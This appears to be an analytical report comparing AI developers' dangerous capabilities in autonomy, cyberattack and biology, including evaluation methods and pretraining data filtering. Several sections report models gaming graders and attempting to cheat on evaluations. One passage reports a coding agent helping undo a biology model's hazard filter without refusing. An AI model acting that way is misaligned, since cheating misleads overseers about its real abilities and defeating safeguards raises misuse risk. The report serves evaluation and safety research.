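Cheating rates have since changed on at least one test. The security company Gray Swan ran 25 scenarios that measure how often models game an evaluation. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*. If models behaved similarly on METR's tasks, the scoring method would now matter most for xAI and Google. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* still lists gaming of graders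 among the new Astra's problems, so the 0.8% rate may be too low.

### Time horizons beside general scores

A model's general ability offers a rough check on its horizon. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. METR finds that 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends, so the rule should hold approximately for both:

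h₂ / h₁ = 2^((E₂ − E₁) / 5)

E is a model's score on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 162, so Sol's horizon should be about 5.3 times GPT-5's three hours, or 16 hours. That is close to METR's standard estimate of 11.3 hours and within its interval. It is also about METR's minimum estimate for Mythos Preview, so the general score suggests that Sol was roughly level with Anthropic's best model.

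OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released within days of each other in September 2026, rank differently depending on the index used. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra 166 points on the general index and Fable 5.1 164, which predicts a horizon 1.3 times as long for Astra. On Epoch AI's separate software score, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164, and the same rule would predict that its horizon is 1.5 times as long as Astra's. This second figure is rougher because the rule comes from the general index. But METR's tasks are mostly software, and some of Astra's general lead comes from mathematics, where it set a record of 170, so I expect Astra's horizon to be shorter than its general score predicts.

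Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is the clearest past example of a short horizon. Its horizon of 39 minutes was less than half of o3's 92, a gap equal to about six index points by the rule of thumb. *tdko's Shortform* describes the result as worse than expected for a model otherwise so good, though it had never done especially well on software repair. The gap is probably not a quirk of the scale, because both horizons were above 30 minutes, where difficulty rises steadily with task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for models, so a large multiple in that range can reflect a small gain in ability.

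### Research tasks and self-replication

METR's first comparison of models with specialists in AI research used seven realistic tasks, with 71 attempts by 61 specialists. METR reported that agents built on OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperformed the specialists when everyone had two hours. The specialists gained more from extra time, however, so the results did not show that either company's model could take over a research project.

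Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's tests with much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). Models continued to improve exponentially on some skills but were weaker at judgment than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

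Epoch AI got a similar result when it tested six models on its own office work (Kelly Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The six included the two models with the highest general scores, but none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, so the result doesn't show how the developers rank.

Tests of business workflows separate the developers a little better. On one that Artificial Analysis (2026) ran, Astra scored 69%, xAI's Grok 4.6 67%, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 62% and GPT-5.6 Sol 60%. Without error margins, the two-point gaps mean little, but xAI and Z.ai were clearly close to OpenAI on this kind of work. METR's log could make both look far behind because its latest xAI model is Grok 4 and it has no Z.ai model.

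Self-replication is a model's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep running there without permission. It draws on several skills, such as obtaining computing power and setting up software on new machines. In 2025, METR judged the risk of self-replication low for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max because the model was a small step beyond GPT-5, had no important changes in design or training, and had a time horizon in line with the trend. This assessment adds little to a ranking of developers because it covers one company's model and relied partly on the time horizon.

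### Why the companies' own research measures can't be ranked

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents complete real research tasks. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. A company's average therefore depends on which jobs its researchers hand over. If agents did only these two kinds of work, their average would be 52% with half the tasks in monitoring, and under 39% with a quarter.

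In September, OpenAI also published a figure of 3.1 days of agent work for each day a human researcher worked. Fortune (2026) reported this as research output, but eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that it measures how long the agents ran, and that OpenAI hasn't shown that output rose by the same factor.

The main evidence about Anthropic compares how fast its models improve now with how fast they improved before. METR spent 11 weeks inside the company and published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's best estimate was that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), though METR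 stressed that this number is very uncertain. In informal polls, staff guessed that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR considered very weak evidence.

OpenAI's figure measures a level of success and Anthropic's measures a change in speed, so neither can be converted into the other. Even if both companies reported a change in speed, the one that accelerated more could still be improving more slowly. For example, if one company went from gaining 12 index points a year to 18, and another went from 8 to 16, the second would have accelerated by a factor of 2 instead of 1.5 but would still gain fewer points a year. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with the leaders, which would raise its factor without putting it ahead.

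The two companies' figures also cover different models and different evidence. Anthropic's estimate was 1.7 until METR included models the company hadn't released. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Outsiders can't check how much of the gain came from AI, or run the same analysis on OpenAI's data.

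Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. But Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and the two companies' researchers set different work, so the gap is weak evidence that OpenAI is ahead. Both horizons are less than one-thirtieth as long as those predicted from general scores, which suggests that a lead on METR's tasks could shrink or disappear in real research.

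The companies' thresholds don't show who leads either, because a company could announce crossing its own first without having the more capable model. OpenAI classified GPT-6.2 Astra as High in AI self-improvement in November, its first released model at that level, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Anthropic's threshold is AI speeding up its research enough to make two years of progress in one, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* METR's overall estimate is a doubling, but its plausible range of 1.3 to 3 extends below and above that threshold.

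### Does the same developer lead in cyberattack and biology?

Mythos Preview, the leader in autonomy in the spring of 2026, was also strong in cyberattack. It had the longest time horizon METR had measured, and in the American government's tests it was far ahead of GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, though the two were level on short puzzles. Some of this agreement is expected, because METR's tasks include cybersecurity. But in February, Opus 4.6 had about twice the time horizon of GPT-5.3-Codex, and the two did about equally well on the British institute's short cyber tasks.

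In September, OpenAI's Astra may have led in cyberattack while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, the skill closest to METR's tests. Astra reached the Critical level in cybersecurity and beat GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench by 100% to 78.5% in OpenAI's own tests. Its lead over Fable 5.1 in cyberattack is uncertain because the two models have no cyber test in common.

OpenAI's own ratings show that capabilities can be uneven even within one company. It rates GPT-6.2 Sol Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology but below High in self-improvement, so a rule that tested only autonomy would have missed it. Only GPT-6.2 Astra has reached High in self-improvement.

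By June 2026, Anthropic had the longest time horizon under METR's standard method, while OpenAI's models had the highest scores on most biology question tests. The ranking therefore appears to reverse between autonomy and biology, but both results are uncertain. Claude models refused many of the biology questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol would lead in both domains if METR discarded the cheating attempts.

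Google is another candidate. In early 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro did at least as well as its American rivals on agent tasks in biology. The year before, Gemini 2.5 Pro had less than half of o3's time horizon. The two Gemini models are from different generations, though, and Google may have improved its software agents in between.

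## Do the measured differences come from the models or from the tests?

A test can make two equally good models look different, or hide a real difference between them. The result depends on how many tokens a model may use, what software it runs in, which version the testers receive, and whether it refuses or cheats. Some of these effects are as large as the gaps between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. They probably don't explain why Anthropic leads GPT-5.5 in exploit development or why Chinese open-weight models trail in cyberattack, because the government institutes tested those models under nearly equal conditions. The danger levels that companies announce for their own models are much weaker evidence of real differences than the institutes' tests.

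### Token budgets

An agent stops when it runs out of tokens, so a tight limit can turn a task the model could have finished into a failure. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures this effect in cyber tests. About 8% of the short tasks were solved only with 10 million tokens or more, and no model finished The Last Ones, the institute's main cyber range, with fewer than 30 million. The best models' 80% time horizon was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

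Tight token limits cut off the longest tasks first, because the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a person would need. Newer models also gain more from a higher limit than older ones. A low limit therefore hides more of a strong model's ability and makes a leader look closer to its rivals than it is. It can also create a small difference, as when GPT-5.5 looked slightly weaker than Mythos Preview on AISI's six longest puzzles until AISI removed the limit.

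Success in AISI's earlier tests rose by about the same number of points each time the budget doubled:

s = s₀ + k log₂(B / B₀)

Here s is the success rate with a budget of B tokens, s₀ is the rate with B₀ tokens, and k is the gain per doubling. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. It gains 25 points over 4.6 doublings, so k is about 5.4. This model would cross a 20% threshold at about 14 million tokens and would appear safe in any test with a lower token limit. Quadrupling the budget would add about 11 points, more than twice the gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview on CAISI's capture-the-flag puzzles.

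Lags in months depend less on the token budget than scores do. For models from the past year, AISI found that time horizons grew about 60% faster on a logarithmic scale when it allowed 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. If horizons double every four months with the small budget, and the leader's horizon is twice its rival's, the rival is four months behind. With the large budget, horizons double every 2.5 months and the leader is 1.6 doublings ahead, which is still a lag of four months. Consistent with this, when AISI repeated its comparison of open-weight and closed models with 50 million tokens per task, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro still matched the same earlier models.

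Token budgets affect scores much more in some subjects than in others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gave models far more tokens than published tests usually allow. Scores rose by about 12 points on very hard mathematics, but by only 0.3 points each on software repair and medical questions. On the cyber puzzles, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. A tight limit can therefore make a model's cyber skill look weak beside its other skills. None of the seven tests covers hazardous biology, so the size of this effect there is unknown.

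Token limits set by different testers are also hard to compare. CAISI allowed 1 million weighted tokens per puzzle, counting all output, plus 23% of new input and 2% of all input, including text the agent reread. An agent that read 20 million tokens, 1 million of them new, and wrote 200,000 would use only 0.83 million weighted tokens. CAISI's limit can therefore be looser than AISI's 2.5 million, which counts every token equally.

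### Agent software and prompts

Developers often test their own models in software built for those models. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that an agent running its small model 3.5 Flash Cyber was competitive with much larger models on CyberGym, a cybersecurity test. The agent could call the model up to five times for each final answer, and the rivals' scores came from their own developers. If a model succeeds on 30% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an agent that makes five attempts and always recognises a right answer would score 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). The comparison is reasonable for judging what a buyer gets for a given price, but it overstates Google's position on which company has the more skilled model.

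The wording of a prompt can affect scores more than the choice of model. For its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. The best and worst of the five models were at most four points apart on each of the three mathematics tests in that report. A standard prompt would probably have made GLM-5.2 look weaker than it was.

CAISI also warns that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, software and budgets. Comparing one developer's own score with CAISI's score for a rival will therefore usually favour the developer that tested itself. Testing every model with the same software removes that bias but may introduce another, because a model may work best with the software its developer trained it to use.

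### Which version of a model

Anthropic gave AISI two versions of Mythos Preview, and the newer one finished The Last Ones twice as often as either the first version or GPT-5.5. The gap between Anthropic's two versions was therefore as large as the gap between its newer version and OpenAI's model, though each model had only ten attempts. Comparing models supplied at different times favours the company that supplies its model later. Using the newer version's score with the original April release date also overstates how far behind the other developers were.

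Testers of open-weight models also have to choose which version to test. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appears to serve the same one to its own users. CAISI then reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two tests to check that compression hadn't weakened the model.

### Refusals and safeguards

Refusals lower scores in cyber tests too, though less than in SecureBio's biology tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, mostly those involving reverse engineering. AISI retried the refused tasks; otherwise, DeepSeek would have looked weaker than it was. Refusals are easy to miss in a table of scores. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes how AISI reviewed 6,390 records of its own tests and found refusals and faults in the agents' use of tools.

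Companies also put filters around a model that block some requests before or after the model sees them. CAISI had the American models' filters switched off, and GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had none because CAISI ran them on its own servers. This made the comparison fairer, since filters would have made the American models look less capable. But CAISI tested every model with its trained refusals intact, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove those. Its scores could therefore understate what a determined user could get from GLM-5.2. The effect is probably small in cyberattack, because GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of the ten exploit-development tasks that CAISI used to check its safeguards.

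Whether to test models with their filters on or off depends on the question. The public can only use the American models with filters on, so a weaker model without filters might be more useful to a criminal. A developer can always use its own model without filters, so the unfiltered score is the relevant one for deciding whether to halt training.

### Contamination

A test is contaminated if its questions or answers were in a model's training data. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's, but on PortBench, CAISI's private software test, GLM-5.2 scored well below the older Opus 4.6. One possible explanation is that GLM-5.2 had learned the public tests from its training data.

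The formula behind CAISI's ability scale offers a rough check. If two models have success rates p₁ and p₂ on the same test, the difference in their abilities is

θ₁ − θ₂ = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

and it should be about the same on an easy test as on a hard one. Opus 4.8 led GLM-5.2 by 0.80 on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, and by 0.77 on PortBench. GLM-5.2 therefore lost no ground to Opus 4.8 on the private test. But GPT-5.5's lead over GLM-5.2 grew from 0.34 to 1.60. Either GPT-5.5 is unusually good at rewriting programs, or both GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 had benefited from familiar problems in the public test. The scores can't show which.

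Astra's tests on ExploitBench, where the model used a published flaw from memory, provide firmer evidence of contamination. Contamination inflates scores, especially for newer models, whose training data are more likely to include a test that has been public for a year.

Private tests reduce the problem. Irregular's short cyber tasks avoid overlap with public challenges, according to its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. Google tested 3.5 Flash Cyber on Chrome flaws that were not yet public. But outsiders can't check private tests, so they work best when an independent organisation runs them on several companies' models.

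### Cheating

AISI defines cheating as reaching a goal by a shortcut that the task rules out, such as searching the internet for a solution or attacking a computer that isn't the target. AISI found cheating attempts in all its cyber capability evaluations, and every model it checked tried to cheat at least some of the time. The rates below come from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

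| Model | Developer | Test runs with a cheating attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs. If AISI ran the other models equally often, the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is about three standard errors, though repeated runs on the same task make it less certain. Smaller gaps in the table could easily be due to chance. More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* attributes the differences largely to how companies train their models. Cheating is therefore a particular problem when comparing developers, because the error it introduces may differ systematically between companies.

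Undetected cheating makes a score too high. If every cheating attempt in the table had succeeded and nobody had noticed, GPT-5.4 would have gained up to 14 points and Mythos Preview up to 8, enough to give GPT-5.4 a false lead of six points. Counting cheating as failure can make a score too low, as may have happened with METR's standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI reviews the records of its published evaluations by hand and says that, to the best of its knowledge, none of the successes it reports came from cheating. Its automated monitor can miss cases, so the cheating rates above are minimums. Asking the models can't replace these checks, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning is also unreliable evidence, since Opus 4.7 produced none in 87% of cheating cases.

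### Do the British tests underrate open-weight models?

AISI says its setup "likely slightly underestimates" the best performance of open-weight models because it didn't tune its tools or prompts for them. Its comparison also doesn't cover what these models could do if an attacker retrained them on cyber tasks.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the four-to-seven-month lag is overestimated. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods with closed models too, and describe their results as a lower bound on what the models can do. The lag is overestimated only if open-weight models would gain more than closed ones from more elaborate methods. At the top of the scale, the measured gap is too small, because even the longest of UK AISI's short cyber tasks are now too easy to show how far Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are ahead of everyone else.

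### What the companies have declared

Comparing companies by their own announcements may be less simple than it seems. The table lists the main announcements by date, along with the gaps in some policies.

| Date | Developer | Domain | Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI | Biology and chemistry | High, as a precaution |
| August 2025 | xAI | Misuse | Policy limits how often a model may answer restricted requests |
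| November 2025 | Google | All domains in its policy | Gemini 3 Pro below every critical level |
| December 2025 | Anthropic | Cyberattack | No threshold in its policy |
| December 2025 | Meta | Autonomy | No threshold in its policy |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Cyberattack | High, as a precaution |
| Early 2026 | Google | Cyberattack | Gemini 3.1 Pro past the alert threshold, below the critical level |
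| August 2026 | OpenAI | Cyberattack | Cannot rule out Critical for Astra |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Cyberattack | Critical |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Biology and chemistry | CB-1 (known weapons) reached, CB-2 (novel weapons) not reached |
| September 2026 | Google | All domains in its policy | Gemini 3.8 Flash below every level |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | AI self-improvement | High |

The tests don't support the idea that OpenAI was ahead in cyberattack throughout 2026, though a quick reading of the table suggests it. In February, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models performed about the same on AISI's short cyber tasks, but only OpenAI declared a level. In the spring and early summer, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the best model at developing exploits, but the table has no cyber declaration from Anthropic.

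It isn't clear whether Anthropic has added a cyber threshold since December 2025. The company rewrote its policy in February 2026. In the same month, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, reported that every member's policy lists advanced cyber threats as a key risk. But a company can list a risk without setting a level at which it must act.

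Definitions also differ. OpenAI's Critical level depends on whether a model can attack hardened systems without human help. Google's work on cyber risk focuses on how far a model could reduce the cost of serious attacks, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*. A cheap model that does routine work well could matter more under Google's approach than under OpenAI's. xAI's limit applies to what a model will answer, so a very skilled model that refuses reliably would stay within it.

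A company can also change its own levels. Google DeepMind (2025) updated its policy in April 2026 to add "tracked" levels in some domains. Gemini 3 Pro could not have reached a tracked level in 2025 because none existed yet.

Google's results also come partly from tests of other models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* relies on tests of the earlier Gemini 3.7 Flash, on the grounds that the new model has no meaningful new capabilities. That declaration does not cover Gemini 4 Argon, the stronger model Google announced at the end of September. The cyber alert for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* summarises, is a warning level that Google sets below the critical level.

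Precaution may be the biggest source of differences in declaration dates. OpenAI made its August declaration about Astra as a precaution. By the model's release, it was saying that Astra "meets the Critical threshold in cybersecurity" (quoted on Alex Goryachev's personal site, 2026). Suppose two companies have equally good models and the same time-horizon threshold. One declares when the top of its estimated range passes the threshold, and the other waits for the bottom to pass it. METR's range for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, a factor of 13, or 3.7 doublings. If horizons double every four months and the range stays equally wide, the more cautious company would declare about 15 months before the other.

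### What a fair comparison needs

Testers first need to run every model at the same range of budgets and report the results at each budget instead of a single score. METR (2026) suggests using the raw score if extra spending hardly changes it, and taking spending into account if the score keeps rising. Testers also need to state which version they ran, switch off filters for every model, and report refusals separately from failures. They need private tasks hard enough to distinguish the leading models, and they need to check the records for cheating.

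However, McFadyen and colleagues point out that a shared setup can still fail to bring out everything a model can do. A halt rule should be based on the most dangerous thing each company could do with its own model, so a fair comparison would first run every model in the same software, then let each developer improve its model's setup within a fixed budget and repeat the test. If the ranking changed, the first result was partly due to the software.

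CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is among the most like-for-like published comparisons of hazardous skills. All the models used the same basic agent software and stated budgets, the American models' filters were off, and one of the software tests was private. The assessment's main weaknesses are that it used only one budget per test and left trained refusals in place. The gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench is hard to explain by unequal treatment in that setup, but the software flaws used in the test are public, and one of the models may have seen more of them in training.

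McFadyen and colleagues handle token budgets better, since they measured performance over a wide range of limits. But their main tests cover only Anthropic and OpenAI, and they took their cyber results from earlier evaluations with a slightly different setup. In their joint test of Kimi K3, UK AISI and the US agency CAISI based the overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone, so they gave that score a wider margin of error than the others. Irregular's tests of Astra were fair but compared only OpenAI models. None of these tests covers Google, Meta or xAI, so most of the evidence on those three companies' cyberattack capabilities comes from the companies themselves.

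## What makes a model strong in one hazardous domain and not in another?

Four choices could make a developer's models uneven: the text they are first trained on, any specialised training that follows, the products the company wants to sell, and whether it trains on a rival's outputs. Researchers have run controlled experiments on the first, mostly in biology, by training models that differed only in their data. These show that a developer can keep much hazardous biology knowledge out of a model with little measurable loss of its other abilities. Cyberattack skill seems harder to separate from ordinary programming, although training aimed at it does raise it. The evidence on product focus and rivals' outputs comes from comparing finished models, which differ in many ways.

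### Leaving hazardous biology out of the training data

Pretraining data filtering removes hazardous material from the text a model first learns from. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without such a filter. The filter first checked each document against a list of hazardous biology terms. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two and went straight into the training data. A small language model could then read the rest and decide which to keep, which took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The strictest version skipped this step and dropped every document with two or more listed terms.

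O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP, a public four-choice test. A model can score 46% on that test without knowing any biology, by always choosing the longest answer. The researchers therefore removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version in which the model never sees the four options together. Random guessing scores 25% on either version.

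The table gives some of the scores from *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, a page published by EleutherAI, the non-profit that trained the models. General ability is the average of four tests of knowledge, common sense and reading. Circuit breaking, which is applied after training, scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. Here the team strengthened it with a second method.

| Model | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options hidden | General ability |
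|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Strict filter throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Strict filter, then a looser one in the last stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| No filter, circuit breaking | 27.4% | 24.4% | 56.4% |

Scores on a four-choice test are easier to interpret after subtracting what guessing would earn. The share of knowledge that survives the filter is

R = (filtered score − 25) / (unfiltered score − 25)

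With the options shown, R for the strict filter is 10.4/18.0, or 58%, so the filter removed about two-fifths of what the model knew. With the options hidden, it removed everything the test could detect. Showing the options probably still rewards some clever guessing, so the result with them hidden is likely closer to the truth. General ability hardly changed. It was two points higher with the looser filter than with no filter, mostly because of one reading test on which the models' scores varied a great deal.

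The models were weak by current standards. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training them once they reached 50% on the original WMDP biology questions, and the best models now score about 88%. The models also weren't trained to follow instructions. The experiment therefore shows that filtering changes what a model can recall. It doesn't show how much hazardous biology a frontier model could work out from the ordinary biology it still learns.

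### A smaller effect at Anthropic

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic on a "medium"-sized model. The filter targeted information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8% (±0.4 points each), a loss of a third of the model's accuracy above chance. If the margins are standard errors, the drop is about five times what random variation would typically produce. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly.

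However, the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing, so filtering could not lower its score by much. The effect might be larger or smaller in a model that performs well on the subject.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic also compared ways of choosing what to remove. The most accurate classifier was Claude 3.5 Sonnet following written instructions, which scored 0.96 on a measure that combines how much hazardous text a classifier catches with how rarely it flags harmless text. A much smaller classifier, trained on examples, scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so the team tried it as a second check on documents the small classifier had flagged. A model trained on data filtered this way did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The team suspects that the documents used to test the classifiers, which it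 had generated with language models, were unlike the real ones. Two companies could both truthfully say that they filter hazardous biology and get quite different results.

When the filter was too aggressive, models got worse at ordinary chemistry and biology first. A company that sells models to life scientists therefore has a reason to filter lightly, which could leave its models with more hazardous knowledge than another developer's.

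### Does the ignorance last?

A developer can also try to remove knowledge after training, which costs far less than retraining. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, the review mentioned earlier, reported success with this on WMDP. But *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) concludes from several earlier studies that a few steps of further training on hazardous text can undo the removal.

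Filtering withstood further training for much longer than earlier protections, which had failed within several hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for up to 10,000 more steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed, and the models still had less knowledge of that material than the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking failed even when the team trained on harmless encyclopedia articles, which had no effect on the filtered models.

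The team considers 10,000 steps a fairly small number. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone who could do that could run it for longer. The team thinks suitable data would be harder to get than computing time, because the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce.

Supplying the facts with the question is an easier way around the filter. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking blocked this, but no combination of protections withstood further training and supplied facts together. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien, the lead researcher, has since warned that companies may rely too much on filtering. He argues that aggressive filtering may work for a time but won't hold up as models become more capable.

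A low quiz score is therefore weaker evidence of low danger when the model can search the internet. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document could also read it without a model. The filter would matter most for knowledge that is hard to find or that a novice wouldn't recognise.

### Models trained on biological sequences

Some models are specialised biology tools that learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Filtering their training data seems to have a less lasting effect than it does in text models. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (October 2026) studied open-weight protein models and found that filtering cut the targeted ability without much damage to the rest, but was "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

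The best-known case of data filtering is Evo 2, an open model trained on genomes, whose developers left out the sequences of viruses that infect people. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that further training can quickly recover the excluded knowledge in some cases. The filtered model may also still contain some useful signals that a simple statistical method can read out. However, *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, reports that Evo 2's predictions of how mutations act had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real effects, which means they explained about 4% of the variation. A model is therefore not necessarily dangerous just because its filter failed.

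The difference may arise because related viruses resemble each other, so a capable model might infer those it has never seen, while a specific fact about laboratory practice is harder to infer. But the studies used different measures and different amounts of further training, so nobody can yet say how much less durable the sequence filters are.

GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that a person with no expertise in biology used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to undo Evo 2's filter in a weekend. The agent never refused. AISI has also started testing whether coding agents can rebuild published biological tools from limited information. A general model can therefore increase biological risk through its skill in software, even if it scores low on biology questions. A test made up only of questions about viruses would miss this risk.

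### Has filtering caused the gaps between companies?

Several developers have mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or whether the filtering worked. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered its open-weight model's data "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that companies reveal little about pretraining because of competition and copyright worries. SecureBio reports in *2025 in Review* that it gave developers lists of dangerous biological topics for their filters.

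The effect of OpenAI's filter is hard to see in gpt-oss-120b's scores, since the model was level with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on WMDP biology. The model might have scored higher without the filter, or OpenAI may have removed only the most dangerous material and left the preliminary knowledge that WMDP tests. Only an unfiltered copy of the same model could show which explanation is right, and OpenAI has no reason to release one.

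The experiments show that filtering can produce a gap in biology, so it could explain one between two developers. But no published comparison has linked any gap between frontier models to filtering. Refusals are a better documented cause of low biology scores.

### Can a developer filter out cyberattack skill?

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that AE Studio, a software company, developed with Anthropic. The method adds small groups of extra neurons to a model, one for each hazardous subject. Training on virology text mostly changes the virology group, and deleting that group afterwards removes the model's knowledge of virology. Each group can be kept or deleted, so one training run with four groups gives 16 possible versions of the model.

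The experiments tested the method on models of 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised kind of computer code. Each subject made up about 0.25% of the general training text. Deleting the part of the model assigned to a subject worked nearly as well as never training on that subject, and further training did not easily restore the removed knowledge. At sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing virology left larger models further behind unfiltered models of their own size, but they still had more virology knowledge than the smaller models. A frontier developer with a good filter could therefore have a model with more virology knowledge than a smaller rival's unfiltered one.

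If the method worked at full scale, a company could choose a model's capabilities almost subject by subject. One firm might sell a version with cybersecurity on and virology off, and another the reverse. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used the method in any Claude model and may never do so.

The result is weaker evidence for cyberattack than it first looks. Roland and colleagues averaged over several versions of the model, so their summary figures don't show whether cybersecurity was harder to remove than virology. They also measured how well a model predicts the next word. A model that predicts security articles badly might still be good at finding flaws in programs, because it learned to read programs from the ordinary code in its general training data. Anthropic similarly cautions that some skills may be too entangled with general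 knowledge for any method to separate.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) gives a more direct sign that the two domains differ. Its method marks hazardous documents with a special token instead of deleting them. In the biology experiment, the researchers mixed in general encyclopedia text to protect the model's other abilities. That wasn't enough in cybersecurity, so they added 4,173 documents about the subject, alongside only 849 marked hazardous ones. They explain that harmless security knowledge is closer to the hazardous kind, so the model tends to refuse too much. This was a design choice in an experiment on one 14-billion-parameter model, but it reflects a real practical difficulty.

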